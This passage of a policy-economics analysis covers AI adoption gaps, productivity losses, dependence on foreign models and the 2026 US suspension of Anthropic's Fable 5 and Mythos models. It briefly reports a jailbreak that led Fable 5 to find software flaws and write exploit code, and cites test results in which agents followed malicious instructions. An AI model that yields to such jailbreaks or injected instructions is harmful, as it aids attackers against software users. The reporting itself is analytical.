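Investment also crosses borders, regardless of how much the investor's country uses AI. Sacra lists GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, as a leader of Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. That is many times the roughly $2.5 billion a year that Anthropic forgoes because of low use in Japan, so Japanese investment may well speed up frontier development more than Japanese caution or indifference slows it.

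## What slower adoption costs in productivity

Japan's low use of generative AI hardly slows frontier developers, but it slightly reduces Japan's output. Japanese workers probably produce about 1% less per hour than they would if they used AI as much as Americans do. The shortfall could reach several per cent by the mid-2030s, but that is uncertain because economists' estimates of how much AI adds to growth differ more than tenfold.

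### Time saved at work

Bick and colleagues asked people who had used generative AI in the previous week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. They counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, so their estimates are probably a little low. American users saved 6.1% of their working hours on average. Since 37.1% of American workers had used AI that week, the average saving across all workers was 2.3% (0.371 × 6.1%). In the six European countries it ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the UK. If workers used the saved time to produce more, AI would have raised productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in the United States than in these countries.

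Most of the gap between countries comes from how many workers use generative AI. The saving across all workers was 2.3 times as large in the United States as in France, while the saving per user differed by at most 27% among the seven countries.

Users reported saving 0.6 hours for each hour they spent with AI. Bick and colleagues consider this broadly in line with experiments, in which gains ranged from 5% for taxi drivers to 96% for radiologists. But the average gain in those experiments was 31%, about half what users reported, and researchers may choose tasks where AI looks promising. AI also doesn't always help. In a Kenyan experiment, an AI business adviser raised revenue by 15% among entrepreneurs who were already doing well and lowered it by 10% among those who were struggling. Both groups got similar advice but followed different parts of it.

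Employers have noticed less of a gain than workers have. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) draws on surveys of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. According to Bloom (2026), executives in these countries reported little effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years. Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found gains, mainly in finance and highly skilled services, but executives perceived larger gains than those measured. Some of the time workers save may go into longer breaks or into work that nobody pays for.

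### Productivity by industry

Bick and colleagues also tested whether output per worker had grown faster in European industries where a larger share of firms used AI in 2025. Their data covered 29 countries. The table shows how much faster output per worker grew each year where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher.

| Period | Main estimate (points a year) | Estimates without outliers, utilities or both |
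|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.25 | 0.10–0.22 |
| 2019–2024 | 1.00 | 0.48–0.74 |
| 2022–2024 | 2.59 | 1.08–1.46 |

Over each of the two later periods, this adds up to between 2 and 5 points of extra growth.

The calculation controls for country and industry. Danish finance might grow quickly because all of Denmark is growing, or because finance is growing everywhere. The controls remove both effects, so the calculation compares Danish finance's growth with what would be expected for its country and industry.

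The first period, 2015–2019, serves as a placebo test. AI use in 2025 can't have caused growth in those years, so a strong link between the two would mean that some other advantage caused both. Bick and colleagues found only a small link, which could easily be due to chance.

They still don't claim that AI caused the later growth, because many other things affect productivity and few firms have used AI for long. The placebo test can't rule out an advantage that began around 2020, such as one from the pandemic's push towards online business. Firms that were growing may also have had more money to spend on AI. When utilities, whose productivity is volatile, are excluded, the link for 2019–2024 is no longer statistically significant.

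Bick and colleagues compared each US industry's growth in output per worker with its own trend before the pandemic. In industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, output per worker grew by an extra 2.9 points between late 2022 and late 2025. Time savings alone can't easily explain that much growth. If an additional 10% of an industry's workers each save 6.1% of their hours, the industry saves only 0.6% of its hours, about a fifth of the extra growth. AI might also be improving quality or leading to new products, but it's more likely that well-run, growing industries adopt AI sooner. The time savings are therefore a safer guide to how much productivity Europe is losing.

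### Workers and firms in Japan and China

In *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, Masayuki Morikawa, an economist at the Japanese research institute RIETI, estimates that more than 20% of workers in Japan use AI for their jobs and that their average gain is 6%. Output per hour across the economy is therefore a little over 1% higher than it would be without AI. The gain per user is almost the same as the 6.1% Bick and colleagues found for the United States, but Japan's total is about half the American 2.3% because fewer people use AI. The difference between the two totals is the source of the estimated 1% loss from slower adoption. The comparison is rough because Morikawa multiplied the share of a worker's tasks done with AI by the gain in efficiency, while Bick and colleagues asked about hours.

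A more detailed survey covers Japan's machinery industry. In November 2025, Morikawa (2026, *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*) questioned 1,609 workers who had also answered a year earlier. The share using AI had risen from 14.4% to 34.2%. Users did about 12% of their tasks with it and felt 19% more efficient at those tasks. The average gain per user was 3.4%, but the median was 1%, because a few heavy users pulled up the average. Across the industry, the gain rose from 0.7% to 1.1% in a year, and more than four fifths of the increase came from the growing number of users. These gains are based on workers' own judgement of their efficiency.

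Comparisons between firms are less informative. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity of Japanese Firms and Workers* (Morikawa, 2024) found that Japanese firms using AI were more productive and paid higher wages, but they may have been better firms before they adopted it. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) compares firms in several countries and attributes part of adopters' lead to the skills and technology they already had. *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (OECD, 2026) reviews a study of 12,000 EU firms, which estimated that adoption raised output per worker by 4% in the short run.

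Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, used patents to identify Japanese firms that develop AI. Business shifted more strongly towards the most productive firms in industries with more AI development. But a firm can hold AI patents and have few employees who use chatbots, so this is weak evidence of how much low use reduces productivity.

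Research on Chinese firms has a similar weakness. It mostly covers publicly listed companies and infers their AI use from patents or keywords in annual reports. These studies usually find that AI use is correlated with higher productivity, but a company that writes a lot about AI may only be trying to impress investors.

### Estimates for whole economies

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth multiply the share of work that AI will change by the gain on that work. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate. It assumes that AI could profitably do about 5% of tasks within ten years, as MIT Sloan reports, and cut their cost by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade, which Acemoglu lowered to about 0.5% because some of the tasks will be harder for AI to learn.

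Cunningham (2025), a collection of forecasts, includes one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that is much higher than Acemoglu's. They assumed that AI would make people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work makes up 60% of the economy, for a total gain of 0.6 × 30% = 18%. Their assumed gain for the affected work is about twice Acemoglu's, but the share of work they assumed AI would affect is 12 times as large. The forecasts therefore differ mainly over how much of the economy AI will reach in ten years, which depends partly on how fast it is adopted.

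*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates each country's productivity gain by combining a 30% gain per task with the share of tasks that AI can speed up and the share of firms likely to use AI intensively by 2034. The researchers expect that share of firms to be between 30% and about 60% in the United States, and between 15% and 50% across France, Italy and Japan. They had no comparable survey for Japan, so they estimated its current rate, the starting point for its projection, from its skills, industries and digital infrastructure.

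| Estimate | Country | What it measures | AI's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Output per hour, as converted by the OECD | 0.12 |
| Morikawa | Japan | Output per hour | About 0.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Japan | Output per hour | 0.2–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States | Output per hour | 0.4–1.3 |
| Baily and co-authors, in Cunningham | United States | Output per hour | About 1.7 |

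Morikawa's figure for Japan consists of 0.3 points from time saved and 0.1 from faster research and development. This would be substantial in a country where productivity grows by less than 0.5% a year.

Some forecasts are far higher than Acemoglu's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projects economic growth of 10–20% a year (cited in Bloom 2026, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*). Growth that fast would require AI to do most work, including research, and to be adopted with few delays.

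Acemoglu's estimate already looks too low. Wages make up roughly 60% of an economy's costs, so the 2.3% of hours that American workers say they save is worth about 1.4% of output, more than twice the total gain Acemoglu estimated over ten years. This assumes the saved time becomes useful output, which is doubtful given the executives' answers. But Acemoglu's study and the one by Filippucci and colleagues both relied on a list of tasks that the language models of 2023 could speed up. AI agents can now do much more, so slow adoption may mean more lost output than either study implies.

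The range in Filippucci and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how much productivity Japan would lose by adopting AI slowly. An extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, the slow scenario, raises output per hour by 2% after ten years. The fast scenario's 0.8 points raise it by 8%, so output per hour ends up about 6% lower on the slow path. Part of that gap exists because the fast scenario also assumes more capable AI. Even if Japan adopted AI as fast as the United States, it would probably gain less, because the industries that AI affects most, such as finance, software and professional services, make up about 15% of its economy, compared with 25% of the American one.

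National statistics don't yet show whether faster adopters are gaining. According to the OECD, output per hour in 2024 grew 2.2% in the United States and 0.2% in the EU, and fell 1.3% in Japan. But in 2025, growth slowed to 1.7% in the United States and rose to 1.4% in the EU and about 1.3% in Japan. Output per hour can also rise because companies buy more equipment, so economists also look at total factor productivity, which RAND describes as what remains after accounting for better-skilled workers and more capital. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the two measures were moving in opposite directions in the United States.

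### Whether late adopters catch up

How much productivity a country loses by starting slowly depends on whether it later catches up. In "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?" (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separated how late a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there use it. Over two centuries, the delay before technologies reached poor countries shrank, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them grew. They found that late arrival explained much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

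A hypothetical example shows why intensity of use matters more in the long run than a late start. Suppose full use of a technology raises output by 10%, and the leading country reaches full use at a steady pace over ten years. A country that starts three years late and follows the same path catches up in year 13, having lost 30% of one year's output in total. Another country starts on time but always uses the technology only 60% as intensively as the leader. It loses a total of 20% of a year's output by year ten and another 4% every year after that, which adds up to a full year's output by year 30.

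Generative AI arrived in Japan and Europe almost as soon as in the United States, since anyone there could open ChatGPT in a browser. Earlier technologies took longer to arrive. For example, Demirer (2026) notes in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* that American shops adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European ones. The gap in generative AI is therefore mostly in how much people use it, though it's too early to tell whether lower use is a slow start or permanent.

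Europe's experience with computers suggests that slower adoption can reduce productivity growth. Bick and colleagues report that output per hour rose by 88% in the United States and 30% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025. Economists have linked the gap to greater American use of information technology, but that can't explain all of it. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth during the 1990s boom. Ten years at that rate would add 10% to 16%, while American output per hour rose 45% relative to the euro area's over the three decades.

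Computers raised productivity mainly where firms reorganised their work, so buying them later did not close the gap. American-owned firms operating in Europe gained more from information technology than their European competitors, and better management accounted for most of the difference. According to Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, American police departments that bought the same computers as more successful forces but kept their old management saw no improvement.

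Rules can also hold back the use of technology that is already available. Demirer's research found that European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, Sadun (2026) expects generative AI to depend even more on how firms are organised than computers did, because firms don't know in advance which tasks it will help with, and senior experts may resist changes that devalue their skills. Productivity may follow a J-curve, falling while firms experiment and retrain staff, then rising once the changes work. Sadun predicts longer delays and wider gaps between countries.

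Workers can adopt cheap tools without waiting for their employer, which Demirer gives as a reason for more optimism. In the early 1980s, some American employees smuggled personal computers into the office and claimed them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". Such informal use could help Japan catch up in the number of users, but an employee with a chatbot can't redesign an insurer's claims process.

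Gaps in adoption between European countries have widened. Bick and colleagues find that the standard deviation of firms' adoption rates across countries rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. But average adoption also more than doubled, so the lagging countries have not clearly fallen further behind the leaders in proportional terms.

### Cheaper tools and lost experience

A late adopter can buy better tools for less. Algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a task that needs $60 of computing power this year might need only $10 next year. This matters most for agents that work for hours at a time, because ordinary chatbots are already cheap or free. Early adopters also benefit from lower prices, so a late adopter saves only what early adopters spent on the expensive early versions. A late adopter can also learn from earlier mistakes. An insurer in Osaka could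 copy a claims system that worked in Chicago and avoid the ones that failed, though it would still have to retrain its staff.

However, late adopters miss out on experience. In Morikawa's survey of the machinery industry, people who used AI in both 2024 and 2025 had a productivity gain of 6.0% in 2025, compared with 1.9% for new users. Learning probably explains only part of the difference. The experienced users' gain was already 5.3% in 2024, so another year of practice and better tools together added only 0.7 points. Many of them had probably started early because AI suited their work. If experience is worth 0.7 points a year, someone who starts two years late would initially be 1.4 points behind a similar worker who started on time.

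An individual worker who starts using generative AI a year or two late therefore seems to lose fairly little productivity. A country could lose much more if its firms put off reorganising until their competitors have finished.

### What lost output means for safety

Lost growth leaves a country with less to spend on protecting itself. Japan's economy produces somewhat more than ¥600 trillion a year, so losing 1% of output would mean losing about ¥6 trillion. The government collects roughly a third of national income in taxes and social contributions, so it would lose about ¥2 trillion a year in revenue, compared with a defence budget of about ¥9 trillion. Some of that lost revenue could have replaced old hospital computers or paid for more police to investigate online fraud.

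The lost revenue would make little difference to AI safety research, which Japan can afford with or without higher productivity. If each employee cost ¥20 million a year, an AI safety institute with 200 staff would cost ¥4 billion, or 0.2% of the lost revenue.

Giving up 1% of output could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule gives a rough threshold. Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it arrives, and half of users unable to switch back. The expected annual loss is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the damage a disaster would do to users who can't switch back. Waiting is worth 1% of output only if that damage exceeds two years' output. Waiting must also prevent the harm, and Japan loses the output whether or not its firms use the time to develop safeguards.

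A country that gains productivity early doesn't automatically become safer either. Acemoglu notes that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may do society more harm than good even though they add to measured output. Richer countries don't always take more precautions. Chinese managers reported more safeguards than Japanese or American ones, although China is much poorer per person. If the housing office in Osaka saved 2% of its clerks' time, it could use that time to check more letters before posting them, or it could leave the next vacancy unfilled.

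## Whether slower adopters become dependent on foreign models

A country that adopts generative AI late still needs a supplier, and Japan and most of the EU rely mainly on American companies. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from the newest models overnight. Slow adoption doesn't seem to be the main cause of this dependence, because some of the world's heaviest users rely on foreign models too. For now, low use limits the damage a cut-off would do, but a slower adopter may take longer to switch suppliers if it has few engineers who can judge and replace what it buys.

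### What a cut-off would cost

Foreign-model dependence is reliance on AI models or computing services that a foreign company or government could withdraw, alter or reprice. The share of use that runs on foreign models doesn't show how much a country stands to lose. For a withdrawal, a rough formula is

expected yearly loss = V × f × p × d,

where V is what AI adds to the economy in a year, f is the share of it that runs on foreign models, p is the chance of a withdrawal in any one year, and d is the time in years that users need to find a replacement.

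AI probably adds about 1% to Japan's output, or ¥6 trillion a year. Suppose 90% of this gain depends on foreign models, replacing them takes three months, and the chance of a withdrawal is 5% a year. These three inputs are invented. A complete withdrawal would cost ¥6 trillion × 0.9 × 0.25 = ¥1.35 trillion, and the expected loss would be about ¥68 billion a year.

If Japanese workers used AI as much as Americans do, V would roughly double, and the expected loss would rise to about ¥135 billion. The loss would rise by the same amount if low use left Japan so short of engineers that switching to a replacement took six months instead of three. So low use reduces the expected loss only if switching still takes less than about six months.

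The formula treats all uses alike, so it understates the danger of losing access for a few of them. An office that loses its chatbot can write its own letters for a while, but a bank that loses its best tool for finding software flaws, while attackers keep theirs, could lose far more than the hours the tool saved.

### Models, cloud services and chips

A model runs on chips in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computing power. A country can depend on foreign suppliers for one of these but not another.

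| | Models | Cloud services | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Domestic | Domestic | American designs, made mostly in Taiwan |
| China | Mostly domestic | Mostly domestic, but some developers rent American chips in other countries | Domestic and American designs, with US limits on the best ones |
| EU | Mostly American, with Mistral of France as the main local developer | Mostly American | American designs |
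| Japan | Mostly American | Mostly American | American designs |

In 2025, over 90% of Chinese users preferred domestic models, according to Xinhua's report on CNNIC's figures. This doesn't measure how much they used those models. It also doesn't show what they would choose in an open market, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China and the authorities there require public chatbots to register.

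The evidence for Japan and the EU is less direct. A chatbot with a Japanese name may run on an American model, so even its users may not know whose model they depend on. But Japan had no model among the world's top 200 in 2025, and France was the only EU country with one. American models are therefore probably used for nearly all of the demanding work in Japan and most of it in the EU. For example, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japan's three largest banks secured access to tools from Anthropic and Google, and that OpenAI promised a specialised model to some Japanese banks.

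Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%. A German firm that switches from an American model to Mistral's may therefore still run it in an American company's data centre.

Models are usually the easiest of the three to replace. A company whose staff only use a chatbot can open an account with another supplier the same day. A company that has built an agent to process insurance claims must rewrite the agent's instructions and retest it, because a different model makes different mistakes. Deeper adoption therefore makes switching harder. Fewer Japanese firms than American ones have connected generative AI to their own data, so most Japanese firms would have less to rebuild.

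Moving between cloud companies takes longer, since a customer has to transfer its data and retrain its technical staff. The EU's Data Act addresses part of the problem by banning switching charges from January 2027. Chips are the hardest to replace, partly because so much AI software uses Nvidia's programming tools. But a country's existing chips keep working if the seller stops deliveries, whereas a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers within hours.

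### Domestic models and public money

Japan's economy ministry started its GENIAC programme in 2024 to help Japanese developers pay for computing power, and has since supported dozens of projects. Later plans are much larger, with about ¥387 billion set aside in the government's 2026 budget for domestic models, data and AI for robots. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model, which SoftBank, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and other companies would build.

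Japan's ¥1 trillion over five years is about $1.3 billion a year. Anthropic alone owes $69.8 billion for computing power and leases in the 12 months after September 2026, more than 50 times as much. Japan is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier by this route, though it could build good models for narrower purposes. For example, the telecoms company NTT designed its tsuzumi 2 model to run on a single chip, so that a hospital or town hall could keep confidential documents on its own premises.

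The EU has chosen to spend mainly on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It later decided to support up to five. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, but not on American chip designers, who would probably supply most of the chips.

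Mistral, Europe's strongest developer, raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, in a funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. France's best model trailed the frontier by seven months in 2025, according to Microsoft. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can match a seven-month-old frontier model with only about 35% of the computing power that the leader needed.

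A seven-month lag matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that was among the world's best last spring can still draft a letter about housing benefit perfectly well, but it is a much weaker substitute for a newer one when a bank is defending itself against attackers who have this autumn's models.

### Whether low use causes the dependence

Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 don't show that countries that use more AI depend less on foreign models. Among the six countries compared at the start, average use was 41% in the three with a top-200 model and 54% in the three without one. The group without one includes the two heaviest users, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Six countries are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if low use were the main cause of dependence.

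South Korea shows that a country can build its own models and still use many foreign ones. In 2025, South Korea and Japan each accounted for 3.7% of worldwide activity on Claude.ai, an American service. Japan has about 2.4 times as many people, so Koreans used the service more than twice as much per person.

Domestic developers may need domestic customers, but wider adoption reduces dependence on foreign models only if the extra revenue makes local models good enough to win customers from foreign ones. Suppose a country spends ¥100 billion a year on AI, including ¥10 billion on products from its own developers. If spending doubles and the shares stay the same, local developers receive an extra ¥10 billion, but spending on foreign suppliers also doubles, from ¥90 billion to ¥180 billion. The extra revenue seems unlikely to make local general-purpose models competitive with those of rivals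 that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Success is more plausible for specialised products, such as software for Japanese medical records.

China's developers had plenty of domestic demand and a market largely closed to their American rivals. The EU also has many potential customers, but its market is much more open, and American companies won most of those customers. Market access and money for computing power therefore probably matter more than the adoption rate.

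Low use may do more harm by limiting people's skills. A buyer needs people who can test whether a model works in Japanese, notice when an update has made it worse, and switch to a competitor's model. JIPDEC's survey of Japanese firms suggested that using AI eases the shortage of such people. But a small group of experts could do much of this testing for a whole country, so the country can become a competent buyer without every office adopting AI.

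### Who got the strongest models, and when

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026. Because it was so good at finding software flaws, the company gave it to selected organisations for defence instead of releasing it to everyone. In June it released two versions of a newer model, giving the public Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and trusted partners Mythos 5, which had fewer. The table shows how access changed.

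| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| April | Some American companies and groups gain access to Mythos |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries gain access, including Japan's government and several Japanese financial institutions |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and a small number of partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both new models for everyone after a US government order |
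| 26 June | The US government lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | News outlets report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has gained access to Mythos 5 |

Japan gained access to the Mythos AI model partly through its government's contacts in Washington. Adnkronos' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, on 12 May that access would come within two weeks. Access came after three weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

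The EU waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, and that by the time ENISA could test the model there was a newer version, 5.1, which remained closed to the agency.

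Japan was not among the last countries to get access, despite its low use of generative AI. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, although its home market is not large. Diplomatic ties and testing expertise seem to have mattered more than adoption, but Anthropic has not published how it and the US government chose among countries.

### The June order

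Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the release. The order barred all foreign nationals from both new models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

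The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which defends the company's own product, argues that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same code. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

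The damage was probably modest. The models were only days old, so few customers had built much around them, and Anthropic's older models kept working. In the formula, d was close to zero for most users. A similar order covering every American model would be far more serious, but that has not happened.

Still, the order applied to people based on their nationality, regardless of where the computers were. Katayama thought Google had an advantage as a supplier to Japanese banks because it already runs data centres in Japan. A local data centre can keep data in the country, but it wouldn't have exempted Japanese customers from an order like this one.

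American customers lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That gave the US government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to identify their users. If developers build such controls, a future order could shut out only foreigners, and the US government would face less domestic pressure to lift it.

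Customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic worked with the US government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. When the filter stops a request, an older model answers instead. This change may well have made the model safer, but a programmer in Osaka had no say in it. Subscribers had to buy extra credits to use Fable 5 after 7 July, which was a commercial decision and not part of the order.

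OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol after a government review of the model's cyber capabilities.

### The November rule on chips

In November 2026 the US government introduced a new rule on access to computing power. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best American chips, but some had been renting them in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls states that the rule should stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

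According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone who supplies advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, less than 1% of the number of chips planned for one European gigafactory.

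The rule applies worldwide, so it would cover a data centre in Osaka that rented more than this amount to a Chinese developer, even if the centre had originally bought its chips for another purpose. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. A country that owns the hardware therefore still depends on the government of the country that designed it.

Losing this access could set Chinese developers back considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Chinese people could still use their current chatbots, but the models would improve more slowly.

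The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. Microsoft may therefore find it easier than a Singaporean company to install new chips in Singapore, which would push local customers towards American cloud services. Singapore is on the list despite its very high use of AI, while Japan, where use is low, is not.

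BIS also says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. This makes a general cut-off of Japan or the EU less likely, because the United States would lose customers and influence. But policy can change quickly. The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and controlled some model weights. The next administration had said, four months after the Diffusion Rule came out, that it would not enforce it.

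### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also clash with a supplier over how they may use its model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

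In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

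If a developer's control over its model is a risk to its home government, it is surely a greater risk to foreign governments, which are smaller customers and can't regulate what the developer does in its own country. A ministry in Tokyo that objected to a supplier's terms could do little except accept them or buy elsewhere. The supplier's home government might also press the supplier to change those terms.

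However, some supplier restrictions reduce risk. A limit on mass surveillance, for example, protects people the government might otherwise watch, so a country that is no longer bound by any foreign supplier's terms isn't necessarily safer.

### Several suppliers

Japan's draft second AI plan recommends running several models side by side. This protects well against a single company failing or raising its prices, but less well when all the companies are subject to the same government, as the Japanese banks' suppliers are.

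Suppose that each year, each supplier has a 2% chance of withdrawing its model for reasons of its own, and there is a 3% chance that the US government orders all American suppliers to stop serving foreigners. With one American supplier, the chance of losing access is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9%. With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02², or about 3.0%. If the second supplier is European and unaffected by American orders, the chance of losing both falls to 0.049 × 0.02, or about 0.1%. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why a European model can be a better backup than a second American one, even if the European model is less capable.

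Each extra supplier also sees some of the customer's data and needs its own safety checks. Many Japanese firms already struggle to check one.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can remotely switch off a model whose weights a user has downloaded. Open-weight models are therefore the cheapest way to guard against a provider withdrawing access, and users also decide whether and when to update them.

Moonshot has published the weights of several of its Kimi models. Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips can hold them. A ministry or a large hospital could afford one such server as a reserve, though serving a whole country would take thousands. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced everything in the Amazon report on Fable 5, so for that task at least, an organisation with a Kimi model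 would have lost little.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them may exchange one form of dependence for another. A Chinese developer can't take back a model it has published, but it can keep its next one closed. Its models may also avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or contain weaknesses that are hard to find by testing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported in 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but a prospective user could check the result by repeating the test on its own tasks.

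A model that no government can withdraw can benefit a country's hospitals but harm people elsewhere, because fraud rings can also keep using it and users can remove its safeguards. If Japan downloads a model that is already public, this risk hardly changes. If it pays for the release of a stronger one, harm elsewhere could rise, which would count as leakage.

### Training models at home

*Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sakana AI of Tokyo and 360 Security of Beijing had both launched alternatives by 27 June, 15 days after the suspension order. Companies can advertise an alternative much faster than customers can confirm that it is as good, so these quick launches are weak evidence of how well Japan could manage without Mythos.

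A domestic model is expensive insurance against losing access to foreign ones. If Japan spends ¥200 billion a year on one, and a withdrawal of foreign models would cost ¥1.35 trillion, the spending pays for itself only if the chance of a withdrawal is at least 15% a year. That optimistically assumes the domestic model could replace everything lost. If Japan used AI as much as the United States does, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so domestic models become a better investment as adoption rises. They may also bring benefits such as better performance in Japanese, trained engineers and some bargaining power over prices.

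Another developer could make the frontier race slightly more dangerous, as in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but a Japanese company many months behind would put little pressure on the leaders. The greater risk may be at home, if a government that has spent ¥1 trillion on a national model hurries it into hospitals and ministries before anyone has tested it properly.

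## Whether slower adopters lose influence over international rules

A country that buys its AI from abroad can still help write the rules that foreign developers follow. Critics of slow adoption expect slow adopters to lose this influence because they think companies and other governments will listen mainly to countries that use AI heavily. There is little evidence of this so far. Japan led work on an international code of conduct for AI developers when fewer than one in ten of its people had ever used generative AI. The EU, where workers use AI less than Americans do, can now fine American developers and restrict sales of their models. Low use could still reduce a country's influence later, either because developers would have less business to lose there or because its government became afraid to regulate.

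### Where influence comes from

| Source of influence | How it works | Does it depend on the country's own use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Developers accept the rules so that they can keep selling there | Partly, because sales depend on use |
| Frontier developers at home | The government can give them orders directly | Very little: the United States leads the frontier but ranks 21st in use |
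| Technical experts | They draft standards that companies elsewhere adopt | Indirectly, since people learn by working with AI, but a small group is enough |
| Diplomatic initiative | The government proposes agreements and brings others together | Very little |

Even market size depends more on population than on the adoption rate. The EU has about 450 million people and Singapore about 6 million. If only 1% of people in the EU used generative AI, the EU would still have more users than Singapore, where nearly two thirds of working-age people use it.

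### The Brussels effect

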